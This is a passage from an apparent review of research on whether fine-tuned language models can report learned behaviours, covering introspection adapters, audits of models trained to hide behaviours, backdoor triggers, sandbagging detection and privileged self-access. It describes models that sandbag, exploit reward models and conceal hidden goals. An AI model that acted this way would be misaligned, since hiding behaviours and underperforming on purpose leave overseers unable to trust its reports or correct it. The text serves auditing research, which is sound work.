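An agent built on GPT-5.1 also did poorly, even with 100 queries to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The adapter succeeded without the trigger in the prompt, so the weights must store the topic in a form that a question can elicit without the trigger.

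Goel and colleagues then retrained the adapter to report the same models' three-digit trigger codes instead of their topics, and the result was very different. For each of the five original models they tried, the adapter named the right code for 0 of 100 test models. Random guessing would get an average of 0.5 codes right in 500 attempts, so the result is consistent with chance. It also makes a true success rate above about 0.6% unlikely.

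Unfamiliar answers cannot explain this failure. There are only 1,000 possible codes, so each was the right answer about five times on average across the 4,660 training models, whereas the topics in the test were all new. The adapter had been trained to produce nearly every code but still could not connect a code with the weights that detect it.

The experimenters compare the task to finding the input that makes a program print "yes" when the program stores only a cryptographic hash (a scrambled version) of that input. Someone reading the program can see that some input makes it print "yes", but not which one. The experimenters call this partly speculation. A three-digit code is also much easier to find by trial than a hashed input. At 100 replies per second, someone who knew the format could find the code in under two minutes by trying all 1,000 possibilities on ten prompts each, although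 this adapter could not make the model state it.

Each adapter also worked for only one kind of report. In a second experiment, each model learned 100 news stories that spread the content of one headline over many sentences without stating it. A new adapter recovered the headlines well, scoring 4.22 with Qwen3-4B. But the headline adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. An auditor who does not know what kind of change to expect would not know which adapter to use.

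### More kinds of behaviour

*Introspection Adapters* (April 2026) addresses this problem. Its training set has 682 models in eight categories, all fine-tuned from the same original model, which was Llama-3.3-70B in most of the main experiments and a Qwen3 model in some others. Some of the fine-tuned models bring up tidal pools in any context, some play down fire risks, and some always choose the cheapest home. Others have conditional behaviours, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. The correct answers are first-person descriptions of the behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". For some categories, the experimenters removed or rewrote training replies that named the behaviour, so that a model could not simply repeat them.

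The first stage trains the adapter only on correct answers, using the same loss as Goel and colleagues, averaged over many differently worded questions. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the adapter to prefer correct answers over wrong ones. This is meant to reduce false reports, which are self-reports of behaviours the model does not have.

For this stage, the experimenters set aside a tenth of the behaviours during the first. They had the adapter describe these unfamiliar models, and another language model scored each description from 1 to 10. They then formed pairs of a good description y⁺, with a score of at least 7, and a worse one y⁻, at least 2 points lower. Some pairs combined the true description with one of an unrelated behaviour. In its standard form, the DPO loss for a pair is

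L = −log σ(β [log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)])

where p is the current probability of a description, p₀ is its probability at the end of the first stage, β is a fixed number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as training makes the good description more likely relative to the bad one. This stage improved the adapter's accuracy both on held-out behaviours of the training kinds and on models built in other ways.

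The size of the model mattered even more. With only the first stage of training, the rate of correct reports on held-out behaviours rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, larger models were no better at reporting on themselves, and the rate stayed under 10% at every size.

Adding categories to the training set had a more limited effect. With Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the score on held-out behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, a set of models that some of the same researchers helped build by different methods, the score rose from 1.9% to only 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

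These percentages also depend on a lenient grader. Under its instructions, "I have issues with response length" counts as a correct report from a model that gives very long answers, although it doesn't specify whether the answers are too long or too short. A report can also count as correct even if it leaves out the condition for the behaviour.

### Models with something to hide

AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as covertly favouring a country's interests. Their developers also trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. The obstacle to getting them to report it is therefore this training, which neither the topic models nor the French model received.

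In the standard test, an investigating agent talks to a model, uses one or more auditing tools, and submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right. With the larger Llama adapter as its tool, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that reads a model's internal activations.

With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models (89%) gave at least one correct description. The agent's lower success rate suggests that it often could not tell which description was correct, though the two figures measure different things.

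A harder case is a model that its developers trained to exploit a reward model, which scores replies during training. It had learned dozens of habits that the reward model wrongly favours, and had learned to conceal why it had them. In response to 100 general questions, it reported 2 of 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it. It had picked up one of the 16 by generalising, without direct training. But it never reported the aim behind all the habits, which was to get high scores from the reward model. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, so it had no training in naming a purpose that connects many.

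For covertly fine-tuned models, the reports described the effect of the training but not the condition that triggered it, which had appeared only in user messages.

### Does the adapter bring out knowledge or add it?

Evidence from small adapters suggests that they help a model report information it can already use, rather than decoding weight changes it could never use itself, as a large adapter might. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer kept 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on all layers. Even adding a fixed vector at layer 20 raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the unaided rate. Because this vector is the same for every fine-tuned model and every prompt, it cannot decode what a particular model has learned. That information must already be in the model's activations, close to a form that the later layers can turn into words.

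The experimenters looked for signs of what a model had learned using the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into output words as though they came from the last layer. One model had learned to add safety warnings about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. When they asked it about itself without the adapter, related words appeared in the middle layers and faded before the end. With a rank-1 adapter, these words appeared more strongly and lasted through the final layer. Adapters placed late in the network worked less well, as one would expect if they rely on later layers to produce the answer.

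This is consistent with the model having knowledge that it doesn't use when asked. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that adds warnings to everything may activate words about protective gear whenever it is about to write, whatever the question. The constant-vector account of behavioural self-awareness also predicts this. Testing one behaviour can't show how often information about a narrow, conditional habit is as accessible.

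Another experiment tested whether the adapter only detects what has changed since its training. It used two AuditBench behaviours that the models never reported unaided. When fine-tuning added the behaviour after the adapter's training, the model reported it in 22% of responses for one behaviour and 26% for the other. When the original model already had the behaviour during the adapter's training, the rates were 8% and 10%, even though no training answer had mentioned it. So the adapter can also bring out older behaviours, but much less often.

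### What a report is worth

The experimenters acknowledge that a model with the adapter often describes habits it does not have, especially when they apply the adapter to the original model. Many of these habits come straight from the adapter's training set. The false reports occur because every model in the main training set has a behaviour to report, so "nothing unusual" is never the right answer.

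The mix of behaviours in the training set also affects the reports. When the experimenters added models that play harmless roles to the training set, correct reports from one group of AuditBench models with harmful habits fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that training on so many harmless behaviours made the adapter less likely to predict harmful ones. A report therefore depends partly on which behaviours were common among the training models, as well as on what the model under test has learned.

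How much a single report should change an auditor's mind depends on how often models without the behaviour give the same report. Two models from the UK AI Security Institute sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an adapter whose training included other sandbagging models, 33.0% of their responses claimed some form of sandbagging, as did 15.8% of responses from comparable AuditBench models that do not sandbag.

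Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model sandbags, and its first response claims that it does. By Bayes' rule, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) = 0.033 / 0.175 ≈ 19%

If 1,000 such models gave one response each, the claim would appear in responses from 33 of the 100 sandbaggers and 142 of the other 900 models, so most of the claims would be false. A response without the claim would be even weaker evidence, lowering the chance that the model is a sandbagger from 10% to about 8%.

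Asking more questions adds limited evidence because the responses all come from the same model and adapter. If some harmless feature of the model prompts one false report, it will probably prompt others. Five claims of sandbagging in a row would raise the chance that the model sandbags to about 82% if the responses were independent, but the shared source makes the real figure lower. An auditor would do better to take many responses, work out how often the model claims to sandbag, and compare that rate with the rates for many models known not to sandbag.

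That comparison is the weakest part of the evidence. The 33.0% comes from only two models, and the 15.8% from models with other hidden faults. The experimenters had no harmless Llama models for comparison, and they note that the adapter might be responding to an incidental similarity between the two models and its training set. The content of the reports adds to the doubt, because most of them described a model that answers some kind of question wrongly unless the user gives a password. That is how the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set behave, not the two under test.

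One possible improvement is to let the auditor check a report by asking a direct question. An adapter also trained on yes-or-no questions was over 90% accurate when asked whether a model had a particular behaviour.

### An adapter for a single model

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the published Qwen3-14B introspection adapter on their eight fine-tuned models. They reused the questions from their test without help, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five responses described the behaviour. The share of hits ranged from 1.00 for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies when the prompt contains a French cue to 0.00 for the model that replies entirely in French after the marker.

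Small differences in training could lower the hit rate, just as a different behaviour could. When the experimenters taught the French-phrase habit again with the same data but a larger LoRA adapter and other changed settings, the hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Two of the perfect scores may also partly reflect memorisation, because a reconstruction of how the reporting adapter's developers divided their data put both datasets in that adapter's training set. Kutsyk and Zieliński could not confirm this.

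At least 99% of the French model's responses were confident false reports. Even on the thorough control model, the adapter lowered the hit rate from 0.55 to 0.36, mostly by replacing accurate answers with invented quirks.

Their alternative, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report, is a new adapter for each model under test. Its training requires the data that produced the model. The idea is to make the model's activations, while it answers questions about itself, resemble those it has when it is about to carry out the learned behaviour. The experimenters estimate a behaviour direction at eight layers:

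v = average of h over training prompts − average of h over ordinary prompts

where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. In the French model, pushing activations along v could simply make it answer in French. To report the behaviour, it has to mention French without using it.

The experimenters therefore estimate a second direction, s, that separates mentioning a style from enacting it. They wrote 168 pairs of replies with the same content, covering 14 languages, formats and personas. One reply in each pair describes the style in plain English, and the other is written in it. The direction s is the average activation of the mentioning replies minus the average activation of the enacting replies. French was not among the languages, so s could not come from examples of the French behaviour.

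At each layer, the loss combines the two directions with ordinary next-token training:

L = L_text + λ₁ max(0, η − cos(h, v)) + λ₂ max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, and the last two terms are averages over the layers. L_text trains the model to continue openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I", without naming any particular behaviour. The second term rewards movement towards the learned behaviour, but only up to a similarity of η = 0.2. The third applies only when the activations fall below a threshold τ and the model is about to enact the behaviour instead of describing it. Removing any one of the three terms, or replacing v with a random direction, made the self-reports collapse.

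| Average over the eight models | Introspection adapter | Stabilized adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct response | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Responses that were false reports | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The first row makes both methods look more reliable than a single response would be. If each response independently had a one in five chance of being right, at least one of five would be right 67% of the time. Independent raters estimated that false reports fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, somewhat less than the table suggests.

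The method uses the training data, so it might only be summarising them. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for the French model at five points in its fine-tuning. While the marker still had little effect on the model's replies, the hit rate was at most 0.08. Once the model had largely learned the rule, the rate rose above 0.50. The data were the same throughout, so the reports depend on what the model has learned from the data.

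The test does not show that the model finds the behaviour by examining itself. The loss pushes a representation of the behaviour into the activations, and the openings prompt the model to continue with "I". The model might describe any meaningful concept the experimenters supplied this way as its own habit. Training the adapter with a behaviour direction from a different fine-tuned model would help settle this. If the model then described the other model's habit as its own, the reports would describe v regardless of which model it came from.

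For an auditor who already has the training data, the most useful reports describe habits that go beyond the data. An automatic judge labeled 420 of the trivia model's 500 responses with the stabilized adapter, and none with the introspection adapter, as naming its broader habit of giving false answers. These responses used wording such as "I tend to say things that are not true". However, across the models in this test, independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "broad" labels. Someone who read in the data that the capital of Latvia is Paris could also guess that the model had learned to say false things, but not how far the habit would spread.

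Neither adapter solves the problem of naming the trigger. Responses that described the behaviour correctly often invented a condition for it, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish. The scoring still counted these responses as correct. An auditor who tested a Spanish greeting would not get the French reply, and might wrongly dismiss the accurate description of the behaviour as well.

### Changes that nobody planned

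In all these tests, someone had chosen what each model should learn. But fine-tuning also has side effects, and even harmless training data can make a model more willing to carry out dangerous requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues trained adapters to report such changes. They used 213 versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that people had fine-tuned, often for purposes unrelated to safety, and posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

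These models had no planned behaviour to serve as the correct answer, so the experimenters measured how fine-tuning had changed them. They gave 1,523 requests from safety tests, in 13 categories such as malware and fraud, to each fine-tuned model and its original. A language model scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. For each category, the experimenters subtracted the original model's average score from the fine-tuned model's. A rise of at least 0.08 counted as riskier, a fall of at least 0.08 as safer, and anything between as unchanged.

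Yoshida and colleagues also changed the design of the adapter. In a standard reporting adapter, the output of a layer with weights W and input x is

Wx + Δx + BAx

where Δx is the contribution of fine-tuning, and BAx that of the reporting adapter. At that layer, the reporting adapter reads x but not Δx. Their Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter instead computes

Wx + B[A₁ N(Wx) ; A₂ N(Δx)]

where N rescales its input and the semicolon joins two lists of numbers into one. The adapter thus receives the original layer's output and the effect of fine-tuning separately. When the experimenters fed it their sum instead, its score on the five-way version of the hardest Qwen test (which also asks how large the change is) fell from 32.5 to 17.5. The score was macro-F1, which gives rare and common answers equal weight.

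That test used models and categories that the adapters had not met in training. The table shows how often each method correctly chose between safer, riskier and unchanged:

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest training answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking the fine-tuned model without an adapter | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
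| Standard reporting adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Delta-aware adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

On Gemma, the new adapter was less than one point better than giving the same answer every time. Its lead on Qwen was larger, but a few models could account for much of it, because the test set contained only about a tenth of the 213 models, divided between the two families. In another test, with familiar models and new categories, the classifier had a higher average score than either adapter. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these classification results do not show a clear practical advantage for training models to report on themselves.

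But a classifier's label, such as "riskier", does not show what changed. A model might still refuse to write malware, for instance, while giving more technical detail than before after a disclaimer. The experimenters therefore also trained the adapters to write free-form accounts, and compared these with ten reference reports that a language model had written after reading the original and fine-tuned models' responses. Both adapters did better than the fine-tuned models alone in all six comparisons, and the delta-aware adapter always did better than the standard one.

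To see where the models form these judgements, Yoshida and colleagues paired models that had become safer with models that had become riskier in the same category. They copied activations from one model to the other just before the second had to output "safer" or "riskier". In late layers, copying the outputs of the original weights changed the answer more than copying the adapter's outputs. This is consistent with the adapter bringing out information that the original weights then put into words. But the adapter has already altered the activations that reach the late layers, so the experiment cannot show how much of the judgement was there before the adapter was added.

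## Which learned knowledge stays unreportable

Reporting adapters brought out hidden topics that were absent from their training data, but no model named its trigger code in 500 attempts. A similar gap exists in people. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and psychologists similarly distinguish procedural from declarative knowledge. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually cannot state the rule their body follows. People may not notice such gaps, because they readily explain themselves anyway. Singh and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) for the finding that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

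The comparison fails in an important way, because even a plain fact behaves like a skill in a language model. Someone who knows that Daphne Barrington directed a film can normally name the film when given the director, or the director when given the film, but a model can use the fact only in the direction it was trained on. A cyclist can also remember riding, whereas a model asked about its habits in a new conversation has no record of earlier conversations. It has to answer from its weights, and it learned to explain things from people's descriptions of how people do them.

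A model's failure to report something it has learned can have at least four causes:

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training never stored the needed mapping | GPT-3 cannot get from a film to Barrington | Train the model on the same kind of question about other facts, then ask about this one |
| The information is active when the model acts, but not when someone asks | A model takes risks only after a trigger, and reports no backdoor | Ask again with the trigger in the prompt |
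| The model has the skill but no accurate description of it | A model adds numbers in one way and describes another | Change something that should matter only if the description is true |
| Developers trained the model not to disclose | A model learns to keep a hidden goal secret | See whether the information is active while the model stays silent |

### Missing, inactive or withheld

Allen-Zhu and Li effectively ran the first test on their invented people, and practice with reverse questions did not help.

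*Introspection Adapters* tested a harder case, using nine models that comply with harmful requests if the requests are encrypted and behave normally otherwise. A program condensed each model's reports into five guesses. One of the guesses identified the harmful compliance in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. But the reports never mentioned a cipher. The names of the ciphers had appeared only in user messages, so the models may never have learned to recall them. Another possible explanation is that the adapter had not been trained on models that use ciphers. Training a new adapter on such models and testing it on an unfamiliar cipher would distinguish between the two explanations.

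A model can fail to report knowledge that its weights store. With reporting adapters, models correctly described unfamiliar behaviours that they rarely described without them, so the information must have come from the fine-tuned weights. An ordinary question may have activated it too weakly to affect the answer, or not at all. When the behaviour has a trigger, including the trigger in the prompt is a simple way to test this, and doing so helped the models that gave harmful answers about Singapore to name the cause.

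The model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit reward models, and penalised for mentioning those models' biases, shows that information can be active in a model that doesn't report it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, looked inside the model for features, which are patterns of activity that each stand for roughly one concept, and found one that represented the reward-model biases. The feature was active in all 100 short questions and statements that the researchers gave the model in chat format, but in only one of the same texts without that format.

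So the model does not need a special prompt to activate what it learned about the biases. The feature also affects the model's behaviour. One bias favours poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The penalty is the most likely reason the model does not describe its goal. A more direct test would be to question a copy saved before the penalty took effect, because a copy that had never learned to conceal anything might also fail to do so.

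Even a model that hid nothing might have given an incomplete answer. Another bias favours chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. Most of the influence towards "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features that did not depend on the bias features. Training had apparently created a direct habit of suggesting chocolate alongside the general goal. If the model had said "I suggest chocolate because reward models like it", that would have been true but would have left out the habit, which had more influence.

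### Adding one way and describing another

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example of a skill that a model has but doesn't describe accurately. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it uses two methods at once. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. For example, if the first narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second finds that it ends in 5, the sum must be 95.

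When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The training text contains many descriptions of carrying and presumably very few of the two routes Claude used. The school method also gives 95, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that Claude used a different method.

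Anthropic acknowledges that the method it used to find the two routes captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. A carrying procedure could in principle run in the part the method misses, but even if it did, that would not show that Claude's explanation came from observing it.

Researchers can sometimes expose a false explanation without looking inside the model, by changing the answer the user suggests. If the explanation presents a number as calculated, but the number changes with the user's answer, the explanation is false. The Biology study gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, along with the user's answer of 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly. Instead, it divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed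 the user's answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. In a comparison problem that needed the square root of 64, the model always got 8, whatever answer the user suggested.

### Asking models about grammar

Language models have learned a great deal of grammar from predicting text, and Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether they can report it. They used 1,048 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For the sentences S₁ and S₂ in a pair, they measured a model's preference directly as

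direct preference = log p(S₁) − log p(S₂)

The researchers then asked each model, in eight wordings, which sentence was better or whether each was acceptable. They measured the strength of its stated preference as the difference in log-probability between the two answers. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights, and did not train them for the task.

The models' direct and stated preferences both usually favored the grammatical sentence, but they often disagreed on the harder pairs. Agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The researchers then looked at only the 294 pairs on which the models differed enough from one another, and the correlation between a model's direct and stated preferences never exceeded 0.25.

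Once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. For example, the answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a model trained the same way from a different random start. The low correlation is therefore not evidence of even limited self-knowledge.

A sentence can be improbable for reasons other than bad grammar, such as a rare word, so a good answer about grammar should not follow the probabilities too closely. Song and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using nearly identical sentences. In a second experiment, they asked which of two words better continues a text, which is exactly what the probabilities measure. The result was the same on all four sets of 1,000 items, including random strings of words.

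Model size had an unexpected effect on the grammar test. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters identified the right sentence more often when judged by the probabilities they assigned, but larger models did so more often when asked. If the larger models' answers were only imprecise reports of their own probabilities, they would be unlikely to be more accurate than those probabilities. These models were probably drawing on what they had read about grammar, which is ordinary declarative knowledge.

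### Preferences that models can report

These failures do not extend to every skill. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the random preferences of 100 characters, using a design that Atkinson and colleagues later repeated. The training set had 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all, and never stated how much weight a character gave to any feature. The weights ranged from −100 to 100, so Macbeth, who was shopping for a flat, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

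The researchers estimated the weights each model was using from 5,000 new choices, then asked it in separate conversations to state them. It could not work them out by looking back at its choices. They later trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlations between the stated weights and the ones that the models used:

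| Who states the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common-sense guessing as the explanation for the reports' accuracy. For GPT-4o, the share of the variation in the weights that the reports account for (the squared correlation) rose from 29% to 55%. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest comparable correlation found in people is about 0.80.

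Practice also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not implanted, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about cereals can influence both the choices and the reports. Practice may also have taught the models to use the −100 to 100 scale better. Researchers could test both possibilities by giving another model the same practice and having it guess the first model's weights.

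Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models introspect, and they suggest that training on choices may simply have created a tendency to report the matching weights. Singh and colleagues also point out that the reports could come from stored knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens.

The contrast with addition may depend on whether the model has words for what it learned. The features of a flat have names, which appear in the prompt both when the model chooses and when it reports, and a weight is easy to express as a number. The two routes for addition have no common names, and the model can give a familiar but wrong description instead. No experiment has yet compared these conditions directly. One could train a model to follow an unusual procedure for a task that people always explain in the same way, then see whether it describes that procedure or gives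 the usual explanation.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Even an accurate report may contain only what an outsider could have worked out. A model has privileged access if it can obtain information about itself that an observer with the same evidence about its behaviour cannot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, describes privileged access as a hypothesis that could justify using models to interpret themselves.

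Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised the standard test. They trained a model, M1, to predict features of its own answers, and trained a different model, M2, on the same records of M1's behaviour. The measure of privileged access is

advantage = accuracy of M1 about M1 − accuracy of M2 about M1

A typical question gave the model the opening "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer at once, without writing out the continuation. After training on 30,000 examples from six datasets, they faced six new datasets:

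| Model whose answers are predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage. More data did not close the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they had not retrained it to predict itself.

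They suspect that the model simulates itself, computing the answer it would give and then reading off the second character without first writing the answer down. This would explain why the models failed at questions about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also limit what the model can reveal, because it needs a prompt to simulate its reply and so could not use this method to find an unknown trigger. If an auditor already has the prompt, it is easier to run the model.

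The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether hints or challenges from a user would sway Llama's answers, a question closer to an auditor's concerns. Llama was 74.5% accurate, while GPT-4o, trained on the same records, was 76.5% accurate.

The main challenge to the positive results is that a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because it would continue the same sentences differently. In their grammar study, Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what similarity explained, but their models had not been trained to predict themselves, so their result does not refute Binder and colleagues'. Repeating the self-prediction experiment with nearly identical models would settle the question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better because they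 have access to their own learned concepts, but does not think this shows that they are aware of how they process information.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. A person who correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer does not meet this standard, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

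They tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, regardless of the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. This is a hard test to pass, because temperature normally takes effect after the network has computed its scores for possible next words. The network's only evidence of the temperature is the words the sampling program chose, which other models can read too.

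Later results are also divided. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with 8 billion weights to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did after training on the same data. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models had an advantage over other models, even more capable ones, on three kinds of question about their own internal workings. One kind was about how the output changes when part of the input is missing.

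*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations instead of direct predictions. Other models could predict a model's behaviour better from that model's own explanations than from explanations by models of other families, including stronger ones. Because the comparison was between families, some of the advantage could again come from similarity rather than privileged access. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reasonably calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. Models sometimes predict themselves better than other models do, but the advantage varies with the question, and researchers have rarely compared a model with a nearly identical one.

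A model's lack of privileged access can help an auditor. If a second model can learn from records of the first model's behaviour to predict it as well as the first predicts itself, the auditor can ask the second model, which nobody has trained to conceal the answer.

### What silence tells an auditor

An auditor cannot treat a model's failure to report a behaviour as proof that the behaviour is absent. Without an adapter, the open version of the hidden-goal model reported only 2 of its 52 habits, so an auditor who made this mistake would have ruled out the other 50.

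How much silence should reassure an auditor depends on how often models with the behaviour report it. Let π be the chance of the behaviour before the auditor asks, r the rate at which models with it report it, and f the rate at which models without it claim to have it. After one response that does not mention the behaviour, the chance becomes

π (1 − r) / [π (1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The table starts from a 10% chance and takes its middle two rates from the Qwen3 models in *Introspection Adapters*. It assumes that there are no false reports, which would make silence slightly less reassuring:

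| Situation | Reporting rate r | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger that models never report | 0% | 10% |
| A fine-tuned model without an adapter | 10% | 9.1% |
| The best Qwen3 adapter, on familiar kinds of behaviour | 77.3% | 2.5% |
| Risk-taking, with direct questions about risk | 100% | 0% |

The last row uses the perfect score from *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. If every risk-taking model admits to taking risks when asked, a model that denies it is probably cautious. This inference only works if the auditor knows which habit to ask about and the model has not learned to hide it.

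An auditor can estimate r by planting known behaviours in copies of the model and asking the copies the same questions. If the copies don't report the planted behaviours, then a behaviour going unreported by the original is only weak evidence that the original lacks it. The estimate will be too high unless the planted behaviours are as narrow as the one the auditor fears and some copies are trained not to disclose them.

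### Training a disposition without naming it

Developers often teach a model a disposition through examples without describing it. For example, a shop might train an assistant to favour profitable products by showing it recommendations that do so. The shop may assume that the assistant cannot reveal a policy it has never read.

Plunkett and colleagues' first experiment is a close test of this assumption, and the assumption fails. Their models reported preferences that the training text never stated, without having been trained to report them. Models fine-tuned with only a rank-1 adapter on one layer could also describe their risky choices and insecure code, so keeping the change to the model small doesn't prevent such reports. A developer can leave the name of a disposition out of the fine-tuning data, but pretraining may already have linked the name to the disposition.

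Developers also can't safely assume that a model will correctly report what it learned. A model taught to be careful with medical questions, for example, might not explain that policy accurately to users. Three of the models that Kutsyk and Zieliński questioned never reported their habits correctly without help. A model may also give the explanation that people usually give, as Claude did with addition.

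A developer therefore has to measure whether the model can state the disposition. Using Plunkett and colleagues' procedure, the shop could estimate from the assistant's recommendations how much weight profit carries, ask the assistant about this in separate conversations, and ask the original model the same questions to see how much of the answer is guesswork. The result holds only for the version tested. Atkinson and colleagues' model could report its preferences only after further training on choices, so an assistant that cannot state its policy today may be able to after the next update.

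Training the assistant on correct reports about some of its dispositions can improve its reports about others. Penalising it for mentioning its policy trains it to withhold the policy but does not remove the knowledge. An adapter still got the hidden-goal model to report some of its habits, so a developer who relies on such a penalty cannot assume that the policy will stay secret.
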